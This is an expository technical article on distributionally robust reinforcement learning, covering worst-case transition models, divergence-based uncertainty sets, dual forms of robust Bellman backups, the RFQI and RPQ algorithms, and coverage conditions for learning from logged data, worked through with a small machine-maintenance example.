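# Learning robust policies from logged data and online interaction: when samples from the worst-case model are needed

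## Robust policies, and the kinds of data they can be learned from

Reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn to make a sequence of decisions from data on how such decisions turn out. Many of these programs are trained in one environment and used in another. A robot controller is trained in a physics simulator before it drives a real arm, and a warehouse ordering rule is trained on last year's demand before it is applied to this year's. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) name healthcare, inventory control and autonomous driving as fields where collecting data on the real system is hard, costly or impossible, so a simulator has to be used instead. The simulator never matches the real system exactly, and real systems also drift as sensors degrade and conditions change.

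Robust reinforcement learning addresses this mismatch by looking for a policy that performs well in the worst of a set of environments around the training environment. However, the data usually come from the training environment alone.

### Decisions in one environment

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a transition model (or kernel) P, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The horizon H is the number of decisions in one episode.

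A workshop has one machine, which is good, worn or broken. Each morning the owner either runs it or services it. Running a working machine earns 1. Servicing it takes part of the day, so it earns only 0.6, but the machine is good the next morning. A good machine that runs becomes worn overnight with probability 0.1, and a worn machine that runs breaks with probability 0.1. A broken machine earns nothing and stays broken. The owner starts with a worn machine and has three days, so H = 3.

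A policy π assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state at every step. Its value Vₕ(s) is the expected total reward from step h to the end, starting in state s. The Q-function Qₕ(s, a) is the same quantity with the first action fixed at a. For the best policy, the two obey the Bellman equation:

Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₕ₊₁(s′), with Vₕ(s) = the largest Qₕ(s, a) over actions a.

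The sum runs over next states, and the value after the last step is zero, so the owner can work backwards. On day 3 a working machine is worth 1. On day 2 a good machine is worth 2, and running a worn one is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. On day 1, running the worn machine is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.71, and servicing it is worth 0.6 + 2 = 2.6. The best policy is to run the machine every day.

The policy's occupancy, which records how often the policy visits each state and action under a given transition model, gives the same value. It includes the probabilities that the machine still works on each of the three mornings, which are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. Each working morning earns 1, so the value is the sum of these probabilities, 2.71. A change in the transition model changes the occupancy even when the policy stays the same, which causes much of the difficulty in robust learning.

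(Many papers use an endless horizon instead and multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) then plays the part of H.)

### An adversary chooses the environment

The transition model of the training environment is called the nominal model, written P°. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes the robust problem as a game. The learner picks a policy, and then an adversary picks the transition model that gives that policy the lowest expected total reward. The adversary must choose from a fixed set of models, called the uncertainty set or ambiguity set. The model it picks is the worst-case model for that policy, and the policy's expected total reward under that model is its robust value. Different policies can have different worst-case models. The adversary represents taking a minimum over the uncertainty set, so the real environment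 need not be hostile.

An uncertainty set can cover the error in estimating P° from a finite sample, in which case more data shrink the set. It can also cover a real difference between training and deployment, which no amount of training data will reduce. The second use is the relevant one here.

Suppose that in the workshop, the overnight risks of wear and breakdown at deployment could each be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. If the owner always runs the machine, the worst case is a breakdown risk of 0.3, and the policy earns 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 2.19. If the owner services the machine on day 1 and runs it afterwards, it works on both remaining days whatever the adversary does, and the policy earns 2.6. The robust owner therefore services the machine, which earns 0.11 less than always running it if the nominal model is right, but 0.41 more in the worst case.

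That calculation was short because the adversary could set each risk separately. The general condition is (s, a)-rectangularity: the adversary chooses a next-state distribution for each state and action independently of its choices elsewhere. (With a finite horizon, it also chooses separately at each step.) The best robust policy then satisfies a robust Bellman equation, which Iyengar proved in 2005:

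Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + min Σ P(s′) · Vₕ₊₁(s′), where the minimum runs over the distributions P that the set allows at (s, a).

Only the expectation has changed. The learner can still work backwards from the last step, and the best policy needs neither memory nor randomness.

Grand-Clément gives a small example of what goes wrong without the condition. From a start state, one action leads to a rewarding state and the other to a worthless one, and both states lead back to the start. The uncertainty set holds two models, which differ in which action is the good one, and the adversary must pick one model and keep it. If a policy depends only on the current state, it can do no better than choose each action with probability 1/2 every time. A policy with memory can choose at random once and use the result to take the good action from then on. With γ = 0.9, his formulas give a robust value of about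 2.37 without memory and 4.29 with it. For general uncertainty sets, even computing the robust value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and most researchers expect none.

But rectangularity can make the worst case too pessimistic. In the same example, a rectangular adversary could send both actions to the worthless state, making every policy worth nothing. In the workshop, one bad batch of oil might raise the risk of wear without changing the risk of breakdown, but the rectangular set also contains the model in which both risks are at their highest. A looser condition, s-rectangularity, lets the adversary choose separately at each state but jointly constrains its choices for the actions there. It is less pessimistic, but the best policy may have to randomise. According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular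 Ambiguity Sets* (2026), these two structures are essentially the only ones that allow this backward calculation in general. Most work on learning robust policies from data assumes the stricter one.

### A limit or a price

The usual uncertainty set contains every model within some distance of P°. The distance is a divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, define three common ones through a single formula, D(P‖P°) = Σ P°(s′) · f(P(s′)/P°(s′)), with a different function f for each:

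- total variation (TV): f(t) = ½|t − 1|, which gives ½ Σ |P(s′) − P°(s′)|
- Kullback-Leibler (KL): f(t) = t ln t, which gives Σ P(s′) ln(P(s′)/P°(s′))
- chi-square: f(t) = (t − 1)², which gives Σ (P(s′) − P°(s′))²/P°(s′)

In the constrained version of the problem, the adversary can choose any distribution P with D(P‖P°) ≤ ρ at each state and action, where ρ is a fixed radius. The workshop's range of 0 to 0.3 around a nominal risk of 0.1 is a total variation set with ρ = 0.2.

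How much the adversary can raise the probability of a rare event depends heavily on the choice of divergence. The first two columns of figures below give the value of each divergence for two changes in a risk. The last column gives the highest probability that an adversary with ρ = 0.2 can assign to an event whose nominal probability is one in a million.

| Divergence | Risk rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | Risk rises from one in a million to 0.2 | Highest risk from one in a million, ρ = 0.2 |
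| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TV | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| KL | 0.15 | 2.26 | about 0.022 |
| Chi-square | 0.44 | about 40,000 | about 0.00045 |

The same radius can allow a stronger adversary under one divergence than under another, so the last column does not rank the divergences. It does show that even the chi-square adversary can make the rare event about 450 times as likely.

Definitions also differ on whether the adversary may use next states to which P° gives probability zero. KL and chi-square rule this out, because the divergence would be infinite. With TV, Lu and colleagues allow it, but many earlier papers do not. This choice can change which policy is best. Suppose the TV adversary with ρ = 0.2 may break any working machine overnight, including a good one that ran and one that the owner has just serviced. A good machine on day 2 is then worth 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 instead of 2, and servicing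 on day 1 is worth only 0.6 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.04. Running the worn machine every day still earns 2.19, so running it becomes the better choice.

The penalised version drops the limit and charges the adversary a price λ for each unit of divergence:

Qₕ(s, a) = r(s, a) + min [ Σ P(s′) · Vₕ₊₁(s′) + λ · D(P‖P°) ].

The penalty counts towards the learner's total, so the adversary moves away from P° only where the damage exceeds the penalty. A larger ρ or a smaller λ makes the adversary stronger. As λ goes to infinity or ρ goes to zero, the problem becomes the ordinary one under P°.

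The two versions can still behave differently. In the workshop example with TV and λ = 1.5, suppose the adversary can use only next states that P° also allows. On day 2 a breakdown costs the owner 1, which is less than λ, so the adversary leaves the risk at 0.1. On day 1 a breakdown costs 1.9, which is more than λ, so the adversary raises the risk to 1 and incurs a penalty of 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. Running the machine is then worth 2.35, and servicing it, at 2.6, is again the better choice. The constrained adversary, by contrast, raised the risk to 0.3 on both days. Panaganti, Wierman and Mazumdar (2024), in *Model-Free Robust φ-Divergence Reinforcement Learning Using Both Offline and Online Data*, report that earlier work proved the two versions equivalent for suitably matched ρ and λ, but they leave an exact conversion between the two as an open problem.

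### Kinds of data access

All of this assumes that the learner knows P°. In practice, it has to learn about P° from data, and how it may collect that data varies widely. The kinds of access below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

The least demanding kind of data is a fixed log of past interaction with the nominal environment, because it requires only complete records and the learner never has to interact with the system. Each record holds a state, an action and the next state. An earlier policy, called the behaviour policy, chose the actions, and the learner cannot influence them.

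With online access, the learner runs policies in the training environment, one episode at a time, and revises them as results come in. It cannot choose to begin partway through an episode, so it sees a state only if its actions happen to lead there. It will also run poor policies while it learns, which uses computing time in a simulator and causes wear and sometimes damage on a physical machine.

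Hybrid reinforcement learning, which Song and colleagues proposed in 2023, combines a log with new online episodes. The log removes the need for some exploration, and the episodes provide data missing from the log. The method has the requirements of both sources, and it also requires that both describe the same environment. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) notes that hybrid methods commonly assume identical transitions and rewards. That assumption fails if the workshop replaced its machine after the log ended.

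A generative model of the nominal environment returns a sampled next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Lu and colleagues distinguish this from a simulator in the everyday sense, a man-made environment that imitates the real one. A flight simulator that can only start on the runway is not a generative model, because it would have to accept any position, speed and fault as a starting point, including combinations that no flight has ever produced. Software can sometimes do this, but the workshop's owner would need a supply of machines with whatever amount of wear the learner chose.

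The last kind of access is to samples from other models in the uncertainty set, which requires changing the transition rule. A simulator with adjustable friction or failure rates may allow this within the range of its settings, but a real system seldom does. Even with such a simulator, the learner must first work out which model is the worst case, because that depends on the policy and on the values of later states.

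The order is only approximate at the lower end, because a log produced by several very different policies may contain states that an online learner would take years to reach. Much of the theory of robust learning has assumed either a generative model or a log with good coverage of the states and actions needed for the analysis. As He and colleagues point out, both assumptions bypass the problem of exploration.

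### Where logged data fall short

Suppose the workshop's log comes from a previous owner who always ran the machine and never serviced it. The learner then has to guess what servicing a worn machine is worth. A wrong guess does more harm than an ordinary estimation error, because the learner picks the action with the highest estimate, which tends to be one it has overvalued, and the log has no data to correct the guess. This is the out-of-distribution problem, in which the learned policy leads to states and actions that the data do not represent.

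In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner can correct its estimates directly through online interaction, by servicing the machine and seeing what follows. Panaganti and colleagues trace the problem with logged data to the error in the Bellman equation at the states and actions that the learner's own earlier policies visit. A log from someone else's policy may give no estimate of that error, but episodes run under the learner's policies do.

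A robust objective adds a second mismatch, because the data follow P° but the policy's score comes from its worst-case model, under which the same policy visits different states. If the owner always runs the machine, it is broken on the third morning with probability 0.19 under the nominal model and 0.51 under the worst-case model. This difference doesn't harm learning here, because the owner has no decision to make when the machine is broken.

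In a modified version of the example, the machine starts out good, and a good machine becomes worn with probability one in a million per day. Ten thousand logged days with a good machine have about a 1% chance of including even one night on which it became worn. This hardly matters for the ordinary objective, because the worn state adds almost nothing to the value of any policy. However, a TV adversary with ρ = 0.2 makes the machine worn by the second morning with probability 0.2, so the robust value depends on what the owner does with a worn machine. He and colleagues call this lack of data an information deficit. New episodes do little to remove it, because they also follow the nominal model, and the learner would wait about a million days for one worn machine. In the extreme case, called support shift, the worn state never occurs under the nominal model.

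Adding online episodes to a log therefore addresses the gap between the old policy and the new one, but not the gap between the nominal and the worst-case model. The learner does not necessarily have to sample the worst-case model, because the minimum in the robust Bellman equation has a dual form that uses only expectations under P°. Yet Panaganti and colleagues, who brought hybrid learning to robust problems, obtained their hybrid guarantee only for TV. For KL, they found that their approach would require online samples from all the transition models, which they call "unrealistic in practice".

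Which kind of access a robust objective needs depends on what "need" means. It can mean that a particular proof uses the samples that access provides, that no method can succeed without the information in them, or only that having them improves results in practice. A better proof may remove a requirement of the first kind, but not of the second.

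## Computing worst-case values from samples of the nominal model

The robust Bellman equation minimizes the expected value of the next state, Σ P(s′) · V(s′), over the transition models P in the uncertainty set. The learner can easily estimate this expectation under P° from a log by averaging its current value estimates for the next states recorded after (s, a). But those next states came from P°, so the average does not directly estimate the expectation under any other model. Computing the minimum directly would require a separate average, and so a separate dataset, for every model in the set. Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, call this "clearly infeasible". They add that the learner does not know which models are in the set, because the set is defined around P° and the learner knows P° only through the log.

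One possible fix is importance sampling, which weights each record by P(s′)/P°(s′) so that nominal data can be used in place of data from P. This requires knowing the ratio for every model, and a few records with large weights tend to dominate the average.

The dual form works better. At a single state and action, the adversary's best choice depends only on the nominal probabilities and the values of the next states. The learner has samples drawn from those probabilities and its own estimates of the values, so it can calculate the adversary's choice without data from the worst-case model.

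### Deriving the dual

Take the penalised problem at one state and action, and write E° for an expectation over next states from P°. Let t(s′) = P(s′)/P°(s′) be the factor by which the adversary changes the probability of s′. The adversary then minimises

E°[ t · V + λ · f(t) ], subject to t ≥ 0 and E°[t] = 1,

where f is the function that defines the divergence. This is already an expectation under P°. The difficulty is the condition E°[t] = 1, which says that the new probabilities must add up to 1 and so ties the choices for different next states together.

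A Lagrange multiplier η removes the condition by putting a price on probability. For a given η, the adversary minimises E°[t · V + λ · f(t) − η · t] + η, and it can now choose t separately for each next state. The correct η is the one that makes the resulting minimum as large as possible. Let f*(x) be the largest value of x · t − f(t) over all t ≥ 0, which mathematicians call the convex conjugate of f. The smallest value of t · V + λ · f(t) − η · t is then −λ · f*((η − V)/λ), and the whole problem becomes

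worst-case value = max over η of { η − λ · E°[ f*((η − V)/λ) ] }.

The minimum over models is now a maximum over one number, η, and the only expectation left is under P°. In their 2024 paper on hybrid learning, Panaganti and colleagues take this result from earlier work on optimisation under distributional uncertainty and use it for every divergence they treat. Any η other than the best one gives a value that is too low, which matters later when the learner has to approximate the best η.

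For KL, f*(x) = e^(x − 1). Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives η = λ − λ ln E°[e^(−V/λ)], and the dual simplifies to

−λ ln E°[ e^(−V/λ) ].

The adversary multiplies each nominal probability by e^(−V/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1, so probability moves smoothly towards low-value states.

For chi-square, f*(x) = (1 + x/2)₊² − 1, where (y)₊ means y if y is positive and 0 otherwise. With u = η + 2λ, the dual is

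max over u of { u − λ − E°[(u − V)₊²] / (4λ) }.

If no next state's value exceeds the nominal mean by more than 2λ, the best u is the mean plus 2λ, and the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance of V divided by 4λ.

For TV, f*(x) is −½ below x = −½, equal to x between −½ and ½, and infinite above ½. The infinite part means that η cannot exceed V_min + λ/2, where V_min is the lowest value among the next states the adversary may use. With u = η + λ/2, the quantity to maximise becomes E°[min(V, u)] for u up to V_min + λ. It never falls as u rises, so the best u is the upper limit and the dual is

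E°[ min(V, V_min + λ) ].

For each unit of probability the adversary moves from a state with value V to the worst state, it incurs a penalty of λ and lowers the expected value by V − V_min. It therefore moves all the probability out of states with values above V_min + λ and none out of the others, which in effect caps the value of every next state at V_min + λ.

### A worked example

Suppose an action can lead to three next states, worth 10, 4 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the nominal mean is 8.4. Let λ = 5.

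With TV, the cap is 0 + 5, so the value is 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.4. With KL, the expectation of e^(−V/5) is 0.8 × 0.135 + 0.1 × 0.449 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.253, so the value is −5 ln 0.253 = 6.87. With chi-square, the variance of V is 11.04 and the best state's value is only 1.6 above the mean, so the short formula applies and gives 8.4 − 11.04/20 = 7.85.

The table splits each result into the expected value under the adversary's distribution and the penalty the adversary pays for moving away from P°.

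| Divergence | Worst-case probabilities of 10, 4 and 0 | Mean under them | Penalty | Penalised robust value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (nominal) | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 8.40 | 0 | 8.40 |
| TV | 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.40 | 4.00 | 4.40 |
| KL | 0.428, 0.177, 0.395 | 4.99 | 1.88 | 6.87 |
| Chi-square | 0.672, 0.144, 0.184 | 7.30 | 0.55 | 7.85 |

Using the same λ for each divergence does not rank them, just as using the same radius does not, and even their order can change. With λ = 10, the TV adversary gains nothing by moving probability, so the value returns to 8.4, while chi-square gives 8.12 and KL gives 7.74. Someone who switches divergence therefore has to choose λ again, for example by checking whether the worst-case probabilities it produces are plausible.

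These calculations used the exact nominal probabilities. A log gives only observed frequencies, and the dual cannot account for an outcome that is missing from the log. Ten records of this action have a 35% chance of containing no transition to the worthless state. Suppose they contain nine transitions to the state worth 10 and one to the state worth 4. The KL estimate is then 8.96 instead of 6.87, and the chi-square estimate is 9.24 instead of 7.85. The TV estimate is 8.5 if the learner takes V_min from the records. If the learner has separate information that a worthless state exists, the TV estimate is 4.9, close to the true 4.4.

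### The constrained problem and its extra term

When the adversary has a hard limit ρ on total variation, the dual is

max over η of { E°[min(V, η)] − ρ · (η − V_min)₊ }.

In the example with ρ = 0.2, the best η is 10, and the value is 8.4 − 0.2 × 10 = 6.4. A direct calculation gives the same value. The adversary moves probability 0.2 from the best state to the worst, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.4.

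(The 2024 paper by Panaganti and colleagues uses λ = 1/ρ to compare error bounds for the two versions under TV. This does not give the same adversary. Here ρ = 0.2 would correspond to λ = 5, but the penalised adversary with λ = 5 moved 0.8 of probability.)

The term with V_min is the only part of this formula that the learner may not be able to estimate from nominal samples from (s, a). Lu and colleagues proved that the formula still holds when the adversary may use next states that have probability zero under P°. V_min is then the minimum over all states, including ones that never follow (s, a) in the training environment. With few states, the learner can search its current value estimates for the smallest, but this is infeasible when the number of states is very large.

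The 2022 paper removes the search by assuming a fail state, which has zero reward and cannot be left under any model in the set. Rewards in the paper are never negative, so no state is worth less than the fail state and V_min = 0. The paper's example is a robot that has fallen and cannot get up, and the workshop's broken machine is also a fail state. If the assumption is wrong and the worst state is worth 2, setting V_min = 0 lowers each backup (one application of the Bellman equation) by a further 2ρ.

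### One function instead of many maximisations

So far each state-action pair has had its own η. With millions of states, this requires too much computation. It also creates a statistical problem, because most pairs occur in the log once or not at all.

The short KL formula loses all robustness when it is estimated from a single record. It gives −λ ln e^(−V/λ), which equals V, so the estimate averaged over the possible next states in the example is 8.4, the nominal mean. This happens because the formula takes the logarithm of an expectation, which one sample cannot estimate without bias. The earlier form, with η still in it, is an average over next states when η is fixed, so one record gives an unbiased estimate. But the learner then needs a good η for each pair, and it cannot get one from that pair's records alone.

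Both papers by Panaganti and colleagues solve this with a single function g(s, a) that supplies η for every pair. The learner chooses g to minimise the average over the log of

λ · f*((g(s, a) − V(s′))/λ) − g(s, a),

which is the dual with its sign reversed. Because the uncertainty set is rectangular, the best η at one pair does not depend on η at any other. A function that can take any value at any pair therefore minimises the average exactly when it minimises every term. In practice g is a neural network or some other restricted family, so it has to carry information between similar pairs, and this is how it copes with pairs that have only one record.

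For constrained TV with a fail state, the loss becomes (g − V)₊ − (1 − ρ) · g. This is the standard quantile regression loss, apart from a term that does not involve g, so fitting g estimates a quantile of the next state's value under P°. When ρ = 0.2, this is the 80th percentile. The adversary takes probability from outcomes above that quantile, which the learner can find from nominal data.

Constrained KL is harder because the logarithm in its dual stays outside the expectation, so a single recorded next state gives a biased estimate. *DR-SAC* (2025), a robust version of a widely used algorithm for continuous control, also replaces a number at each state-action pair with a learned function, but the bias still remains. It therefore first fits a model of the nominal transitions to the log and uses that model to estimate the expectations. The alternative is to keep separate multipliers for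 the radius and the total probability, so that the expectation stays a plain average. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) extends the single-function result to constrained sets for general divergences of this family.

### RFQI and RPQ

Robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), the algorithm in the 2022 paper, learns a policy for the constrained TV problem from a log of N records (sᵢ, aᵢ, rᵢ, s′ᵢ). Its other inputs are a radius ρ and two families of functions, F for the Q-function and G for g. The setting is infinite-horizon with discount γ. The algorithm proceeds as follows.

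1. Start with Q₀ = 0 for every state and action.
2. Fit g. For each record, compute V(s′ᵢ), the largest Qₖ(s′ᵢ, a′) over actions a′. Then choose the gₖ in G that minimises the average of (g(sᵢ, aᵢ) − V(s′ᵢ))₊ − (1 − ρ) · g(sᵢ, aᵢ).
3. Regress Q. Give each record the target rᵢ + γ · [ (1 − ρ) · gₖ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − (gₖ(sᵢ, aᵢ) − V(s′ᵢ))₊ ]. Then choose the Qₖ₊₁ in F with the smallest average squared distance from the targets.
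4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K rounds.
5. Act greedily: in each state, take the action with the largest Q_K(s, a).

Ordinary fitted Q-iteration uses the same loop without step 2, with the target rᵢ + γ · V(s′ᵢ). In the three-outcome example with ρ = 0.2 and g = 10, the square bracket in step 3 equals 8 for a record that leads to the best state, 2 for the middle state and −2 for the worthless one. No state is worth −2, so the individual targets mean little. But least-squares regression estimates averages, and the average of the bracket, 0.8 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 6.4, is the correct robust value.

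RPQ (robust φ-regularised fitted Q-iteration), from the 2024 paper, is the penalised generalisation. It keeps the same loop, but step 2 uses the general loss from the previous section and the bracket in step 3 becomes g − λ · f*((g − V)/λ). Changing the divergence only requires replacing f*. Panaganti and colleagues say they chose the penalised problem because a unified analysis of many divergences was hard to obtain from the constrained dual.

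For two of the divergences, the learner can skip step 2. Under penalised TV with a fail state, the best value of u is its upper limit, λ, at every pair, so the target is r + γ · min(V, λ). Under KL, the learner can regress e^(−V/λ) directly and take the logarithm afterwards. According to the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues used this structure in 2023 in an algorithm for KL alone.

Both papers prove that the learned policy is close to the best robust policy if the log covers enough states and actions. The bound on the gap between the two has three parts. One comes from stopping after K rounds and shrinks like γᴷ, another comes from the limits of F and G, and the last comes from having only N records and shrinks like 1/√N.

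The constants in that last part should be read with some caution. RFQI's constant includes 1/ρ, so its guarantee gets worse as the adversary gets weaker, even though the problem approaches the ordinary one. The factor arises because the proof lets g range up to 2/(ρ(1 − γ)). The best g is a quantile of V and never exceeds 1/(1 − γ), so the factor appears to be an artifact of the proof. RPQ's constant for KL includes e^(1/(λ(1 − γ))), which is about 485 million for γ = 0.99 and λ = 5. This factor at least partly reflects the problem, since a strong KL adversary puts most of its weight on rare, low-value outcomes, and the learner needs many records to see enough of them. But it is an upper bound, and practical performance can be far better.

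The 2022 paper gives some practical evidence for RFQI from simulated control tasks, training on a log and then changing the physics. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the log was a public benchmark dataset from a partly trained policy. After a 30% change in joint damping, ordinary fitted Q-iteration got a reward of about 1,400, while RFQI got about 3,000, almost the same as without the change. On Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, RFQI got around 5,500 after joint stiffness changed by more than 50%, compared with 4,300 for fitted Q-iteration. On Cartpole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, RFQI did about as well as an earlier robust method that collects online data from several models in the uncertainty set.

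These results show that nominal data can be enough to gain robustness in practice, but not that they always are. For some changes, such as Hopper's thigh stiffness, the two algorithms did about equally well, and the paper suggests that the logs may not have been representative with respect to those parameters. The experiments also used a ρ chosen separately for each task from a grid between 0.2 and 0.6, and this choice requires some environment in which to compare the candidates. One of the Hopper logs, though not the benchmark log above, came from a policy trained with a narrower range of motor commands than the nominal range, so that log did not depend on the nominal model alone.

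### What F and G must contain

The guarantees rest on two conditions about the function families, and more data cannot make up for a failure of either.

Dual realizability requires that, for every Q in F, some g in G comes close to the lowest dual loss that any function could reach. Otherwise the learner uses a poor η at some pairs. Every η other than the best gives too low a value, so the exact effect is always excess pessimism. In the constrained example, the correct backup is 6.4 with g = 10, but if G forces g = 4 at that pair, the result is 3.6 − 0.8 = 2.8. The learned policy can then reject a good action only because G fits badly there.

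Making G very flexible causes the opposite error when there is little data. If g can fit each record separately, the solution to the constrained TV problem is g = V(s′), and the average estimate becomes 0.8 × 8.4 = 6.72, which is too high. Under penalised KL, the estimate returns to the nominal mean. The number of records the guarantees require therefore has to grow with the logarithm of the size of G.

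Bellman completeness requires that applying the robust backup to any Q in F gives a function that is also in F, at least approximately. The regression in step 3 can only return a member of F. If the true backup lies outside F, the regression returns the nearest member, and the next round starts from this distorted function. The learner cannot easily detect this problem from the log because, with one next state per pair, a poor fit looks much like ordinary randomness in the targets.

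The 2022 paper states the condition for the exact robust backup, and the 2024 paper states it for the backup computed with any g in G. The 2024 condition is stronger, but it matches what the algorithm does, because the regression targets depend on the fitted g.

Realizability, the weaker condition that F contains the best robust Q-function, may not be enough. Panaganti and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Foster and colleagues that learning from a log can be hard under realizability even when the log has good coverage. That result concerns ordinary reinforcement learning, and the robust problem is at least as hard. Enlarging F does not reliably help, because F must also contain the backup of each added function.

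A family of functions that is complete for ordinary backups may also fail to be complete for robust ones. Suppose the rewards and the nominal transition probabilities are linear in some known features of the state and action. The ordinary backup of any value function is then linear in those features, so linear functions are complete. The KL backup takes the logarithm of an expectation that is linear in the features, so the backup itself is generally not linear. Researchers have not yet found a way to do without robust completeness in general. *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) still assumes it, and uses conditions on the dual family instead of a separate realizability assumption.

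### From one backup to many

With suitable families and enough nominal records, the learner can compute a robust backup without samples from any other model. However, the learned policy depends on a long chain of backups, each of which carries over errors from the one before. The regression keeps these errors small on average over the log, but the adversary shifts weight between next states. In the KL example, it raises the probability of the worthless state from 0.1 to 0.395, so a small error in that state's value affects the backup almost four times as much as under the nominal model. Over many steps, the errors that matter can be those in states the policy visits often under its worst-case model. RPQ never samples that model, but its general proof has to account for errors in those states, so it requires the log to cover them too.

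## Checking whether the logged data cover enough

A coverage condition specifies how well a log must represent the states and actions on which a guarantee depends. Let μ(s, a) be the frequency of state s and action a in the data, and let d(s, a) be the frequency with which some policy visits the same pair under some transition model. The condition limits the ratio d(s, a)/μ(s, a). The coverage coefficient, which many papers call the concentrability coefficient, is usually the largest value of this ratio. A ratio of 20 means that the pair is 20 times as frequent under the policy as in the log. If the policy visits a pair that never occurs in the log, the ratio is infinite.

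In ordinary reinforcement learning, the log only has to cover the best policy. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021 that this condition is sufficient and necessary. If the coefficient is finite, a number of records proportional to it is enough. If it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better policy than the one that produced the log. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that improvement is then impossible "without further assumptions". The workshop's owner might be able to base such an assumption on a manual that describes what servicing does.

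A robust objective needs more coverage from the log, because the log must also allow for the mismatch between the nominal and perturbed environments (Blanchet, Lu and colleagues, 2023, *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*). The workshop example shows the effect of the environment alone. The best robust policy services the worn machine on day 1 and runs it afterwards. If the log comes from exactly this policy, the ordinary coefficient is 1. The machine is worn on the third morning with probability 0.1 under the nominal model, but a model in the uncertainty set can raise this to 0.3, so the robust coefficient is 3. In the version where a good machine wears with probability one in a million, the robust coefficient is about 200,000.

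### Which policies, and under which models

Coverage conditions differ in which policies and models they include. Early work on robust learning from logs, such as Zhou and colleagues' 2021 analysis, required every state and action to appear with at least some minimum frequency. Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, required coverage only of the states and actions that the best robust policy visits. The table lists the conditions roughly from strongest to weakest.

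| Condition | Policies to cover | Models to cover | How the analysis measures coverage | Where it appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform coverage | All | All | Lowest frequency of any state-action pair | Zhou and colleagues, KL |
| All policies, all models | All | Every model within a fixed divergence of P° | Largest ratio, at most √C | RPQ, general divergences |
| All policies, nominal model | All | P° only | Largest ratio, at most √C | RFQI, and RPQ for TV with a fail state |
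| Robust partial coverage | Best robust policy | Every model in the set | Average squared ratio over the log | Blanchet and colleagues, KL and TV |
| Robust clipped single-policy coverage | Best robust policy | Every model in the set | Largest ratio, counting no visit frequency above 1/S | Shi and Chi, KL |

If coverage is uniform, the coefficients for all the other conditions are finite. But uniform coverage is not achievable when there are very many states, because with S states and A actions, some state-action pair must have a frequency of 1/(SA) or less.

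RPQ's condition can be almost as demanding. Values never exceed 1/(1 − γ), so an adversary penalized λ per unit of divergence never gains from a divergence above 1/(λ(1 − γ)). Panaganti and colleagues require the data to cover every model up to that limit. For γ = 0.99 and λ = 5, the limit is 20. Under KL, a model within this limit can make an event certain even if its nominal probability is one in 485 million. The worst-case model for a sensible policy may be much less extreme, but the condition still requires coverage of the extreme models.

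For TV with a fail state, the same paper requires coverage only under P°, not the perturbed models, as Panaganti and colleagues had done for RFQI in 2022. This condition is not always weaker than robust partial coverage. A log that covers all visits under P° can still contain almost no worn machines, which the best robust policy may encounter often under its worst-case model. Conversely, a log that covers the best robust policy in every model may not cover other policies.

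Robust partial coverage and the clipped condition concern the same visits but measure them differently. On the third morning in the workshop, the average squared ratio is 0.1 × 3² + 0.9 × (0.7/0.9)² = 1.44, while the largest ratio is 3. Clipping matters for states that the policy visits very often. It counts any visit frequency above 1/S as 1/S, so the coefficient can be as small as 1/S, but the number of samples in Shi and Chi's bound then includes an extra factor S. (Blanchet and colleagues state that their coefficient is at most the square of the clipped one. That holds for unclipped ratios, but it cannot hold when the clipped coefficient is below 1, because an average squared ratio never is.)

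All of these conditions also restrict the environment. He et al. note that coverage assumptions concern the behaviour policy "and implicitly, the nominal MDP", since the log can only contain states that the policy can reach under the nominal model. One way around this is to use a log whose starting states differ from those at deployment, which Shi and Chi allow. For example, records of second-hand machines that were already worn when logging began would help the owner of a new one.

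### How coverage enters RPQ's error bound

Let π* be the best robust policy and π_K the policy that RPQ returns after K rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between their robust values satisfies

V(π*) − V(π_K) ≤ √C · (γᴷ + √(6ε_F) + γ · ε_G)/(1 − γ)² + c/(1 − γ)³ · O(√(C · ln(|F||G|/δ)/N)).

Here ε_F measures how far the family F falls short of Bellman completeness, and ε_G measures how far G falls short of dual realizability. The two families contain |F| and |G| functions, respectively, and c depends on the divergence, λ and γ.

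The factor √C comes from moving an average from one distribution to another. Regression controls the average size of the error e(s, a) over the log, but the policy's robust value depends on the average over the visits d of some policy under some model. Since d(s, a) ≤ √C · μ(s, a) at every pair,

Σ d(s, a) · |e(s, a)| ≤ √C · Σ μ(s, a) · |e(s, a)|.

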